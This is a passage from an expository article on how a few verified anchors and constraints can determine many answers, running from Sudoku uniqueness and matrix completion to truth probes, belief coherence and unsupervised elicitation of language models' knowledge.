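- **Linear:** an even number of these claims are true, or an odd number. "Same" and "opposite" links are examples.
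- **Two-variable clauses:** "A or B", "A implies B", "A and B are not both true".
- **Horn clauses:** "if A and B, then C", or "A, B and C are not all true". Any number of conditions is allowed, but at most one conclusion.
- **Anti-Horn clauses:** the same with true and false exchanged, such as "if A, then B or C".

For every other kind of constraint, testing uniqueness is coNP-hard. "Exactly one of these three claims is true" already falls outside all four.

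Fixing the value of a claim in any of the four kinds leaves a problem of the same kind, so a fast method still works. To test whether a known solution is the only one, we set each claim in turn to the opposite of its value in that solution and check whether any solution remains. A thousand claims need a thousand runs. For Horn clauses, each run starts from the claims we have set to true and keeps adding forced conclusions until it finds a contradiction or nothing new follows.

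Of the four kinds of constraint, only linear constraints also make it easy to find the smallest set of anchors, because of the exchange property. The contradictions in the last example are both two-variable and Horn clauses, so choosing a solution with few clues is NP-complete for both kinds. Swapping true and false gives the same result for anti-Horn clauses.

Working out how few anchors suffice can be hard even for very simple structures. Suppose a town wants guards at as few junctions as possible, with every road guarded at one end or both. Several arrangements may tie for the minimum, and we want to fix one of them by specifying as few junctions as possible. Horiyama and colleagues prove that this problem is Σ₂-complete for general networks. For networks without loops, they know of no fast method, and their algorithm may need about 1.4143ⁿ steps for n junctions, or roughly 10¹⁵ for 100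 junctions.

### Distances and low-rank tables

Finding positions that match measured distances can be hard even on a straight line. Suppose four devices along a road have measured AB = 3, BC = 5, CD = 6 and DA = 8. Each step from one device to the next goes left or right, and the four steps must end back at A. Going right for the steps of 3 and 8 and left for the steps of 5 and 6 achieves this, because 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. For any such loop, positions exist exactly when the distances can be divided into two groups with equal totals, and deciding whether they can is NP-complete. A loop of 50 devices has about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ patterns of left and right steps, counting mirror images once. James Saxe proved in 1979 that fitting positions to distances is NP-hard in any number of dimensions.

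This is consistent with the fast rigidity tests. For generic positions on a line, a loop of distances always has exactly one shape, so we can certify uniqueness at once, although finding the shape may still take a long search. With special distances, a loop can have more than one shape. If AB = 3, BC = 5, CD = 3 and DA = 5, devices A, B, C and D can be at 0, 3, 8 and 5, which makes AC 8, or at 0, 3, −2 and −5, which makes AC 2.

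It is similarly hard to tell whether a table with gaps can be completed at low rank. In *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, Chawin and Haviv (2025) note that a 1996 paper by Peeters implies this problem is NP-hard for any fixed rank of 3 or more. The problem is connected to colouring networks. Suppose a table has a row and a column for each node, with 1s on the diagonal, 0s where two nodes are linked, and blanks elsewhere. If three colours are enough to give linked nodes different colours, we can fill each blank with a 1 if its two nodes share a colour and a 0 otherwise, and the rank is at most 3.

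Hardt, Meka and colleagues showed in 2014 that the problem can stay hard even when the completed table is allowed a somewhat higher rank and small errors in the known entries. According to Chawin and Haviv, these earlier results hold even if a constant share of all the entries is known.

Their own theorems also cover tables whose low-rank completion has coherence 1, the best possible value. For any factor, such as ten, there is a fixed margin of error that makes the problem hard. For all large enough ranks d, it is NP-hard to find a completion of rank up to 10d that comes within that margin of every known entry, even though an exact completion of rank d exists. This theorem applies to tables of dot products, and a similar one applies to tables whose entries have a fixed maximum size.

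These results concern finding a completion and don't address how to show that it is unique. They leave the positions of the known entries as the main obstacle, because the recovery theorems assume random positions, while the hard tables have gaps in carefully chosen places.

### What happens on an ordinary board

These hardness results all describe the worst cases as problems grow. They don't set a minimum running time for a 9 by 9 Sudoku, and typical cases of a hard problem can be easy. Random problems can also be hard, but in a different way. For example, ℓ₁ minimisation needs more measurements to find a sparse list than are needed to determine it.

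*How Many Clues To Give?* finds the smallest set of clues for a given grid by *bilevel optimisation*, which is like a game between a setter, who reveals as few cells as possible, and an adversary, who looks for a different grid that fits them. If the adversary finds one, the clues don't suffice. To shorten the search, the program first lists some of the grid's unavoidable sets and requires a clue in each.

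The test used 50 grids, with a limit of four days for each run.

| Unavoidable sets listed in advance | Grids solved | Average time (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37 | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 43 | 18 hours |
| 3,000 | 36 | 26 hours |
| 5,000 | 29 | 34 hours |

The program explores many hopeless choices when it has too few sets, and each step becomes slow when it has too many. At least one setting solved 45 of the 50 grids, or 90%, although the abstract gives 95%. The program solved all 25 grids from Royle's list, which were already known to have a minimum of 17 clues, and 20 of the other 25. The specialised hitting-set search took seconds per grid, but it only had to rule out 16-clue puzzles.

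Checking that a given set of clues is enough takes far less time. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (Williams, 2026) compared finding a solution with proving it unique, using 500 puzzles for each number of clues from 17 to 80. To test uniqueness, Williams gave the solver the known solution and had it search for a grid that fit the same clues but differed in at least one cell. If the solver proved that no such grid existed, the solution was unique.

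Two elementary rules were enough to fill the grid in 29,658 of the 32,000 puzzles. A cell with only one possible digit must hold that digit, and a digit with only one possible cell in a row, column or block must go in that cell. Each step is forced, so solving the puzzle this way also proves that the solution is unique. This proof method stays fast on boards of any size. The share is high partly because many of the puzzles have far more clues than those printed in newspapers.

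The difficulty of the remaining work depended heavily on how Williams described the puzzle to the solver. When the description used a yes-or-no variable for each digit in each cell, the solver completed and certified all 32,000 puzzles without recording any search steps, though it did other work beforehand. A second description treated the digits as numbers and required pairs of cells to differ. With that one, puzzles with 17 clues took a median of about 43,000 steps to solve and 88,000 to certify. Certification took more steps than solving in 1,573 of the 1,962 puzzles where either task recorded any steps, and fewer in the other 389.

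Williams also tested 64 puzzles from a collection rated extremely hard. Neither elementary rule can fill even one cell in any of them. Both descriptions, and a third method with a different solver, completed and certified every puzzle within ten seconds per task. With the yes-or-no variables, the number of steps needed to find a solution was almost unrelated to the number needed to certify it (rank correlation 0.03). In the second description, renaming the digits of one 17-clue puzzle from the main collection raised the number of certification steps from 0 to 15,563.

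## Whether a language model's world-view has few degrees of freedom

In the problems so far, the solver knew the constraints, or at least assumed a rank, before verifying the first anchor. A language model comes with no stated constraints. Its *world-view* is all the claims it treats as true and the relations between them, and only experiments can show how tightly those relations constrain the claims.

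Researchers who describe a model's beliefs as low-dimensional may mean any of three things:

- Inside the model, true and false statements differ along the same few directions.
- The model's outputs, or its test scores alongside those of other models, form a table of nearly low rank.
- A change in one belief moves other beliefs in a regular way.

A shared truth direction doesn't necessarily reduce the number of anchors needed. A thermometer measures every room in a house on the same scale, but a reading from the kitchen doesn't give the temperature of the bedroom. Similarly, a million claims can share one truth direction and still take any combination of values, so each would need its own anchor.

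Anchors save work only if the values of some claims limit the values of others, as in the third meaning. A low-rank table can also impose such limits if its entries are the claims we want to settle and it is incoherent, meaning that its information is spread across many cells.

### Directions for truth

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers choose the weights, which define a direction, so that the sum is high for statements labelled true and low for those labelled false.

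Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that such directions carry over from one set of statements to another, including negated statements. A probe might succeed by picking up on wording, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published results with a classifier that sees only the words. On most of the datasets, that classifier does little better than guessing, so wording doesn't explain the probes' success. But some transfers were poor. A probe trained on "larger than" statements judged 55% of "smaller than" statements correctly in Llama-2-70B and only 7% in the smaller Llama-2-13B, which means that in the smaller model the probe found the right distinction but had the sign backwards.

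Bürger and colleagues observed in 2024 that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), this failure depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on the simplest facts separates true from false almost perfectly but gets nearly every negated statement backwards. In the middle layers, such probes work on both kinds. One labelled negated statement can reveal that a probe has true and false swapped, just as one known value determines all the others in a group connected by "same" and "opposite" links.

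Failures between tasks are harder to repair, because the directions differ. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three models and found that probes transferred among tasks of simple factual recall, but the directions for most pairs of tasks were more than 60 degrees apart. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured transfer by the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on the TruthfulQA questions averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. On a fourth set they scored 0.18 to 0.47, although a new probe trained on that set reached 0.99.

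Other results are more favourable. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally judged answers to exam questions better than probes trained on the exam itself. In Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another, but only to some tests of honesty. A single probe trained on all these domains worked on all of them. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on several datasets at once raised one model's scores on two of the question sets by 42 and 33 percentage points, but raised the older GPT-2 models' scores by at most 5.

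Recent models seem to have directions that separate true from false across many kinds of statement, but a probe trained on labels from one kind often misses them. A probe therefore needs verified examples of every kind of claim it will be used to judge. Even a perfect probe would reproduce the model's mistakes, because it measures what the model treats as true.

A language model's beliefs about quantities may lie along a curve rather than a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only on nearby stretches of this curve.

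They then tried to change the model's belief by adding a fixed vector to its activations, a technique called *steering*. Moving in a straight line from 300 towards 700 brought the mean to 500 but made the predictions far too spread out. Moving along the curve largely avoided this. Two numbers, a mean and a spread, describe the belief, so it has few degrees of freedom even though no single direction captures it. The experiment covers only lists of numbers, and nobody has mapped ordinary claims in this way.

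### Low-rank outputs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arrange these probabilities in a table. Each row is an opening text, and each column is a continuation followed by one candidate token. Each entry is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability over all tokens. They built tables from up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, usually keeping 50 likely tokens for each continuation.

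In a low-rank matrix, one row is a weighted sum of others, as Cara's film ratings were of Ann's and Ben's. Golowich and colleagues used this to continue 50 passages without showing the model the passage during generation. They found weights that reproduced each passage's row from the rows of other texts, then used the same weights to mix the model's outputs for those texts and choose 15 new tokens one at a time. The mixed predictions were closer to the model's own predictions for the passage than were those of an earlier version of the model, saved during training. This held even when the other texts were random sequences of tokens, though the match was less close.

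The tables are only approximately low-rank. For OLMo-7b, the i-th largest singular value is roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536. When the exponent is above 1/2, any given relative accuracy can be reached with some fixed rank, however large the table grows, but below 1/2 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table. An untrained version of a smaller OLMo model had an exponent of 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

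An exponent of 0.536 is barely above the boundary, so the fixed rank can be very large. If the pattern continued exactly in an infinite table, rank 8,600 would capture about half of the sum of squares, and capturing 90% would take a rank of about 4 × 10¹³. Errors in the predicted probabilities may shrink faster as the rank grows. Golowich and colleagues measured these errors for ranks from 5 to 500 and found a steady decline that looked much the same for tables of different sizes.

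*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) notes that these logarithms have far more structure than the probabilities themselves. But that structure includes grammar and style as well as facts. Many openings, such as "The bridge opened in", are followed by a year, and the specific year accounts for a small part of the table. An approximation that is good on average could easily get the year wrong. The entries also record what the model would write, so even a complete table would not show which of the model's claims are true.

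### Two numbers behind a hundred benchmarks

Test scores fit a low-rank table much better. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). These filled only 2,604 of the table's 11,172 cells, but a rank-2 matrix of that size has 430 degrees of freedom. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, rank 2 gave the smallest errors. The first factor tracks general ability. The second separates subject areas, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other.

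Their program, BenchPress, first stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together. It then adds a rank-2 correction to an average level for each model and each benchmark, so its completed table can have rank 4 on the stretched scale.

| Scores to predict | Median error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Half of a model's known scores, hidden at random | 4.6 |
| The other scores, from five chosen benchmarks | 3.9 |
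| The other scores, from five cheaper benchmarks | 4.6 |
| Scores of 27 new models, from five scores each and older models' results | 4.8 |

These errors are close to the noise in the data. Repeating the same test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5. The figure of 3.9 is somewhat optimistic because the authors chose the five benchmarks using the same table. Published scores come mostly from popular models on popular benchmarks, so the errors could be larger for combinations that nobody has tested.

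The other evidence for rank 2 comes from blocks of the table with no missing entries, where two factors explain 91% to 98% of the variation between models. But these blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, so its rank can't exceed 5 once each benchmark's average is subtracted. In an earlier, larger study that Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite, Ilić and Gignac found that one factor explained 85% of the variation across 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

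Other researchers choose the known scores one at a time. One rule in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) always adds the task that is hardest to predict from those already chosen.

Scores are averages, though, so they give little information about individual claims. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ possible sets of 100 wrong answers. Scores on five benchmarks can therefore predict the score on a sixth without showing which of its questions the model will get right.

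### One belief behind many answers

Several 2026 studies directly measure links between a language model's answers. They use "belief" for a pattern in the model's behaviour and leave open whether the model believes things the way people do.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in a party game is the secret werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions produced a higher result. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, one for a probability, two for ratings and 13 for yes-or-no decisions.

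If a model acts on a belief, one number z between 0 and 1 should predict all 16 outputs for a case. Smolin and Wilder assume that the log-odds of a "yes" are

a + b × log(z/(1 − z)),

with b positive, so that a stronger belief never makes a "yes" less likely. They fit a and b for each decision on some of the cases. In new cases, they estimate z from the answers to some prompts and use it to predict the others.

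For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of outputs correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case did not noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, predicting from the answer to one direct question about the probability worked over 90% as well as predicting from all the other answers together.

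A strong model's sixteen outputs for each case thus have roughly one degree of freedom, but every case has its own z. For 500 patients, the method reduces 8,000 outputs to 500 unknown values of z. The study did not test whether a model's belief about one patient limits its belief about another.

Smolin and Wilder also gave models equivalent instructions in different words, such as to act if the probability exceeds one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accept a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often required a higher probability before accepting the bet, while the strongest model showed almost no difference between wordings.

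A single model's beliefs can vary from run to run. When two models wrote out their reasoning before giving a probability, about half the variation in their answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning they happened to write. Verifying an answer in one run may therefore provide little evidence about the answer in the next.

### Training one belief and measuring others

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested links between different beliefs. They started from Aaron Beck's theory of cognitive therapy, in which a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts, coping, memory and explanations of events. They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events. All the reactions came from one of six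 core beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

Clinicians wrote a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. Some questions covered topics absent from the training, such as coping or memory. On these questions, the models picked each belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average before training, and picked the trained belief's reply 31% to 41% of the time afterward. Training on neutral replies did not have this effect.

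Between 46% and 52% of replies with the same positive or negative tone as the trained belief expressed that particular belief. If the model had only become gloomier, each of the three negative beliefs would have accounted for a third of its negative replies. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased replies expressing "worthless" more than replies expressing "unlovable".

The models' behaviour changed too. On factual questions that both versions could answer, models trained on "incapable" chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on "capable". The researchers had predicted this effect, and it appeared in all five sets of models they tested.

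This is good evidence that changing one belief can move others, but the beliefs are only loosely linked. Someone who knows the trained belief would predict fewer than half of the untrained replies correctly, whereas a Sudoku rule excludes an option completely. Outside the training setting, the shift fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. In one model, subtracting how much it favored each reply in a neutral context reduced the shift to 6 points, and what remained was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the change in that model was a preference for certain replies in any situation.

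Context can shift broad views as well. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) surveyed eight models on 119 positions about subjects such as human nature, truth and morality. The models agreed on about half of them. A 171-word prompt based on contemplative principles shifted more than half of the 119. Having two copies of a model talk to each other also shifted several positions in similar directions across models, away from mechanical explanations of the world and towards moral relativism.

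These results show that one cause can move many answers, but they don't measure how well one answer predicts another. If all eight models agree on a position, their answers don't vary and so can't be correlated with their answers on other positions. A table with eight rows has rank at most 8, so low rank would not be a discovery. The models also share much of their training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that a position is true. Lopez-Sola and colleagues add that the answers depend on how the questions are worded.

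### Equal answers that respond differently to evidence

Suppose one person has seen one head in two coin tosses and another has seen 20 heads in 40. Both put the chance of heads at one half. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, a standard calculation raises the first estimate to 0.70 and the second only to 0.57. A belief therefore has both a current value and a *weight*, which is the number of new observations it is worth.

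Li, Wu and colleagues (*Same Answer, Different Future*, 2026) measured this weight in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model either a full record of coin tosses or a summary of the counts, which should have the same weight. They then selected records and summaries of 64 tosses that led a model to nearly the same estimate, and added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models they tested this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary.

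| How the model received 64 old tosses | Number of new tosses they were worth |
|---|---|
| Full record, nine models | 20 to 53 |
| Summary of the counts, nine models | 9 to 151 |
| Either form, when the model first wrote out the counts (three models) | 58 to 67 |

The weight given to a summary also depended on how the question was worded. In the largest model, a summary of 64 tosses counted as much as 9 new tosses for a question about the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and as much as 25 for one about the chance of heads on the next toss. Larger models came no closer than smaller ones to the correct weight of 64. Among three newer commercial models, GPT-6 Sol still gave a summary less weight than a record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both about the right weight.

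This adds unknowns for the anchors to fix. Verifying all of a model's current answers would not show how each answer would change when the model reads something new. But the finding comes from coin tosses, and a model may treat facts it learned in training differently.

### Facts that do not carry their consequences

If someone edits a model to place a certain museum in Lyon instead of Paris, the model's answer about which river runs through the museum's city should change too. According to Li and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues found in 2024 that an edited fact fails to carry over to the facts that depend on it. Slocum and colleagues reported in 2025 that how deeply a model holds a fact can depend on whether researchers implant it by prompting, editing or further training.

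Li and colleagues saw something similar with steering. In two models with 8 billion parameters, steering changed the prediction for the next toss as much as a real record of tosses did. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change from steering remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with about 42% of the change from real records. In a third model, the change from steering lasted about as well as the change from a real record.

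A failed edit shows that a rule that holds in the world may not hold among a model's answers. Someone who verifies one answer and deduces the next from geography has established where the river is, but still has to query the model to learn its answer. The failure doesn't prove that the model has no link between the two facts, because the editing method may have bypassed that link.

How well sparse anchoring is likely to work therefore depends on the content. It is most promising for average scores, since a few of them predict the others to within about five points. Broad attitudes are also linked, but too loosely for a few anchors to determine the rest. One anchor may be nearly enough to determine different answers about the same proposition, at least in the most capable models.

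Unrelated facts are the hardest case because knowing one may not help determine another. The opening dates of a thousand bridges, for example, follow no rule that would let us compute one from the others. If a coherent model expresses each date in 16 ways, one anchor per bridge could settle all 16 answers about that bridge, but the thousand bridges would still need about a thousand anchors.

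## From counting anchors to verifying a model's claims

Accounts, histories and scientific theories tie many claims together, unlike a list of bridge dates. A language model makes far more claims than people can check, but the earlier results suggest that people could verify a small share of them and use the relations between claims to determine which of the others are true.

### The premises

The plan rests on five premises:

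1. The truth obeys the constraints.
2. The constraints are tight enough to leave few solutions.
3. The verified claims rule out every solution except the true one.
4. The verified values are correct.
5. The model's own reports obey the same constraints.

As in Sudoku, a unique solution is the true one if the constraints and the anchors are correct. Tight constraints keep the number of checks small. Only conclusions about the model itself need the last premise.

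Imposing the block rule on the 4 by 4 table that broke it gave a single solution with eight wrong cells, even though all four clues were correct. Everyday rules have exceptions too. Anyone who assumes that a government sits in its country's capital will place the Dutch government in Amsterdam instead of The Hague. We can avoid such errors by imposing only rules of logic, such as that a claim and its negation can't both be true, but these rules link few claims to one another.

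That makes the constraints loose, like the one-way implications that left about half of all assignments possible. The best reply is to limit the plan to subjects with tight rules, such as arithmetic, bookkeeping or code, and to verify claims about other subjects one by one.

Even when the constraints are tight and true, the anchors can fail to rule out an alternative, as the diagonal clues did on the 4 by 4 board. A solver can search for a second solution when the constraints are written down, but nobody has written down the constraints on a model's world-view. A second team could instead try to construct a rival account that fits every verified claim, then verify a claim on which the two accounts differ. Finding a rival account would expose a gap in the anchors, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that there is no gap.

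A wrong anchor, like the misreported Sudoku clue, can go unnoticed unless spare anchors contradict it. Spare anchors don't help if all the checkers make the same mistake.

The fifth premise fails when someone edits a model to place a museum in another city and the model's answer about the nearby river stays the same. We don't need this premise if we only want an *answer key*, a list of correct answers that we deduce from the anchors and the constraints.

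### An answer key does not change the model

Completing an answer key does not change the model. We can use the key to grade the model or to train it, but training may change the model's outputs without changing the information inside it.

Misleading text can make a model's answers less accurate while leaving intact the information that a probe reads from its activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) placed a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while a probe that read the answers from the same model's activations scored 82.1% before the change and 83.8% after it.

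### Coherent falsehoods

Suppose a firm's books must satisfy two rules: sales equal cash received plus unpaid invoices, and profit equals sales minus costs. An auditor verifies the cash against bank records and the costs against receipts.

| | True figure | Figure in the books |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received (verified) | 60 | 60 |
| Unpaid invoices | 10 | 30 |
| Sales | 70 | 90 |
| Costs (verified) | 50 | 50 |
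| Profit | 20 | 40 |

Both columns obey the rules and match the verified figures. The books contain a *coherent falsehood*, a set of false claims that satisfies every constraint and contradicts no verified claim. The claims that differ from the truth, here invoices, sales and profit, form an unavoidable set that contains no anchor. The auditor can expose the falsehood by asking customers what they owe, but not by rechecking the arithmetic. With five figures and two independent equations, the auditor needed three anchors but had only two.

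The most troubling coherent falsehood for this plan is the set of answers careful people would give. It agrees with the truth on every claim people can check correctly, so if it also satisfies the constraints, no verified claim can distinguish it from the truth.

### A thousand claims in fifty components

If 1,000 true-or-false claims form 50 components of 20, each linked by exact "same" and "opposite" relations, we can determine them all with 50 checks, one per component. If we pick claims at random instead, this becomes a coupon-collector problem, and we need about 225 checks on average when the same claim can come up twice, or about 200 when it can't.

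If each check has a 1% chance of being wrong, 50 checks leave a 40% chance that at least one component is entirely false. Checking three claims in each component and following the majority takes 150 checks and reduces that chance to about 1.5%, if the errors are independent.

Now suppose that people can't check any claim in one of the components. Verifying the other 980 claims still leaves two solutions: either the answer key is completely right, or it is wrong on all 20 claims in that component. The verified claims give no evidence either way. A reliable link between the uncheckable component and any other would solve the problem. Scientists use such links when they test a theory about something unobservable by its predictions about something they can measure.

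### When the constraints are only tendencies

Most relations between ordinary claims are not exact. If each unchecked claim in the example can be inferred from its component's anchor with 90% reliability, the 50 anchors give about 905 correct answers out of 1,000, but we can't tell which 95 or so are wrong.

To estimate that 90%, we need to check a random sample of the inferred claims. If 90 of 100 are correct, the true share is probably between 82% and 95%. This range applies only to the claims we sampled from, so it doesn't cover claims that people can't check.

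A pretrained language model can replace exact constraints. It assigns a probability to every possible set of answers, and we can choose the most probable set that fits the anchors. The anchors then have to rule out only the false sets that are at least as probable as the true one under the model. If there are no such sets, no anchors are needed.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods for making a model's answers more coherent succeed when the model's prior expectations closely approximate the process that produces the data. For claims that nobody can verify, this condition is about as hard to confirm as the claims themselves.

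### Searching for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues tried to find true answers using only the relation between a statement and its negation. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". A linear probe reads the model's activations and gives the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average of

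(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving both statements a probability of one half.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer gave 67.2%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

The method does not determine which side of the probe means "yes". When the two probabilities add up to 1, swapping them for every question leaves the formula unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the correct answers and reported the better one. If the probe were always right or always wrong, one anchor would identify the correct version. With a probe that is right 71% of the time, one verified answer has a 71% chance of picking the correct version, and the majority of nine has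 a 92% chance. Burns and colleagues also suggest using claims of the form "A and B" to find which side means "yes" without labels. This could work because reversing every truth value turns "and" into "or".

Weak signals need many more anchors. Three anchors keep the risk of choosing the wrong sign below 3% if the probe is right 90% of the time, but about 360 are needed if the probe is right 55% of the time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found this problem in a statistical model of repeated judgments by language models. Where the two classes were hardest to separate, the chance of ranking a random positive item above a random negative one was 0.650 without labels. Labelling 5% of the items reduced it to 0.517, barely better than guessing, because the labelled version did not assume a direction and sometimes chose the wrong one.

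The sign is only part of the difficulty. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that any set of answers to the questions can achieve a perfect score. If each question is arbitrarily labelled "yes" or "no", with p⁺ set to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" and p⁻ set to the opposite, both terms of the formula are zero for every question.

The formula links each question only to its own negation, so 1,000 questions form 1,000 components and need 1,000 anchors. Any links between questions must come from how the model represents them and from the limits on the probe. These may favour truth or something else.

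To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each movie review shown to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Methods that use no labels had previously separated positive reviews from negative ones. Their accuracy now fell to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word. In another test, each prompt included a fictional expert's opinion of the review. The methods learned to predect that opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

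One anchor could determine the sign of such a probe without revealing that the probe tracks Alice's opinions. Revealing this takes a verified review on which she is wrong. Her opinions were random, so ten random anchors would almost certainly include such a review. If she were right 95% of the time, it would take 59 random anchors to have a 95% chance of catching an error. If she were wrong only where people can't check, no anchor would reveal this.

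### What coherence can recover

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's own predictions to link different questions. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation*, searches for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It also applies simple rules, for example that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds and revises labels, mostly keeping changes that improve the labels' score.

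The team then trained or prompted Llama models with these labels and compared the results with those from correct labels.

| Task | Accuracy with the method's labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

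The search used no verified labels. The eight starting labels did not act as anchors, because performance fell only moderately when all of them were wrong. Unlike contrast-consistent search, this method uses words such as "true" and "false", whose meanings the model has already learned, so reversing every label generally lowers the score.

The method did no better than guessing when the target was a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. The pretrained model had no basis for linking that preference to better poems. Zero anchors can therefore be enough when the model already tends to give the intended answers, but not in general.

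The blog task comes closest to testing claims beyond human ability, since people were right only about 60% of the time. But the researchers knew the answers from the bloggers' own profiles. Success there shows that people can obtain better answers than they could give themselves, but not that the method would produce the truth when people share an error that no record could expose.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods without labels came close to the same results. They also found that the test on common misconceptions leaked information, because its consistency rule gave two answers to a question the same label exactly when their true labels matched. All the answers to a question therefore formed one component with two solutions, and a single obviously false answer could settle the labels of the others.

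On preferences between chatbot replies, the accuracy of the original program's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Without verified labels, a user would not know when to stop it. On larger training sets for maths and chatbot replies, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

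Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on harder datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They replaced internal coherence maximisation with a method that needs less computation and had produced labels of similar accuracy. In one test, the prompts asked whether politicians' statements were true, but nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. A few verified claims that would be labelled differently by truth and by political leaning could expose this mistake, but a method without labels has no such claims. Canavan and colleagues point out that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the answers.

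### Adding a few labels

A few correct labels can have a large effect. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy after training on ten labelled exam questions, but even 1,024 did not reliably bring out what Llama-3-8B knew.

Ten known exam answers, or anchors, help to select a way of answering that the model has already learned, but they can't logically determine thousands of answers in unrelated subjects. Suppose a model could label the questions in 1,000 ways, each unrelated to the truth and so matching a random anchor half the time. About one of these would match all ten anchors by chance, while the chance that any would match 17 anchors is less than 1%. The number of anchors needed depends on how many alternatives the model has, and the selected answers can still contain the model's own errors.

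This also explains why imperfect labels can be useful, although a single false anchor can ruin a Sudoku. Mallen and Belrose assumed that labels from a small model cost a tenth as much as correct ones. In their main comparison, buying only the cheap labels worked best when the budget could buy at most 64 correct labels. A mixture worked best when the budget could buy about 256 to 512, and correct labels alone worked best from 1,024 upward.

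In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) added correct labels to internal coherence maximisation, which they used to predict the most common answers to survey questions in different countries. For the three countries with the worst results, they fixed four labels, one in each quarter of the data.

| Country | Labels where the model was least certain | Labels chosen at random | Labels chosen by a standard active-learning method |
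|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 76% | 61% | 72% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 42% | 37% |

The choice of questions mattered greatly for Nigeria, but all the searches used the same random seed, so some of the difference may be luck. The labels also record opinions, which researchers can check by asking people, so the test gives no evidence about facts that nobody can check. Finally, a model may be confident about every part of a coherent falsehood, in which case choosing uncertain questions would never select a claim that could expose it.

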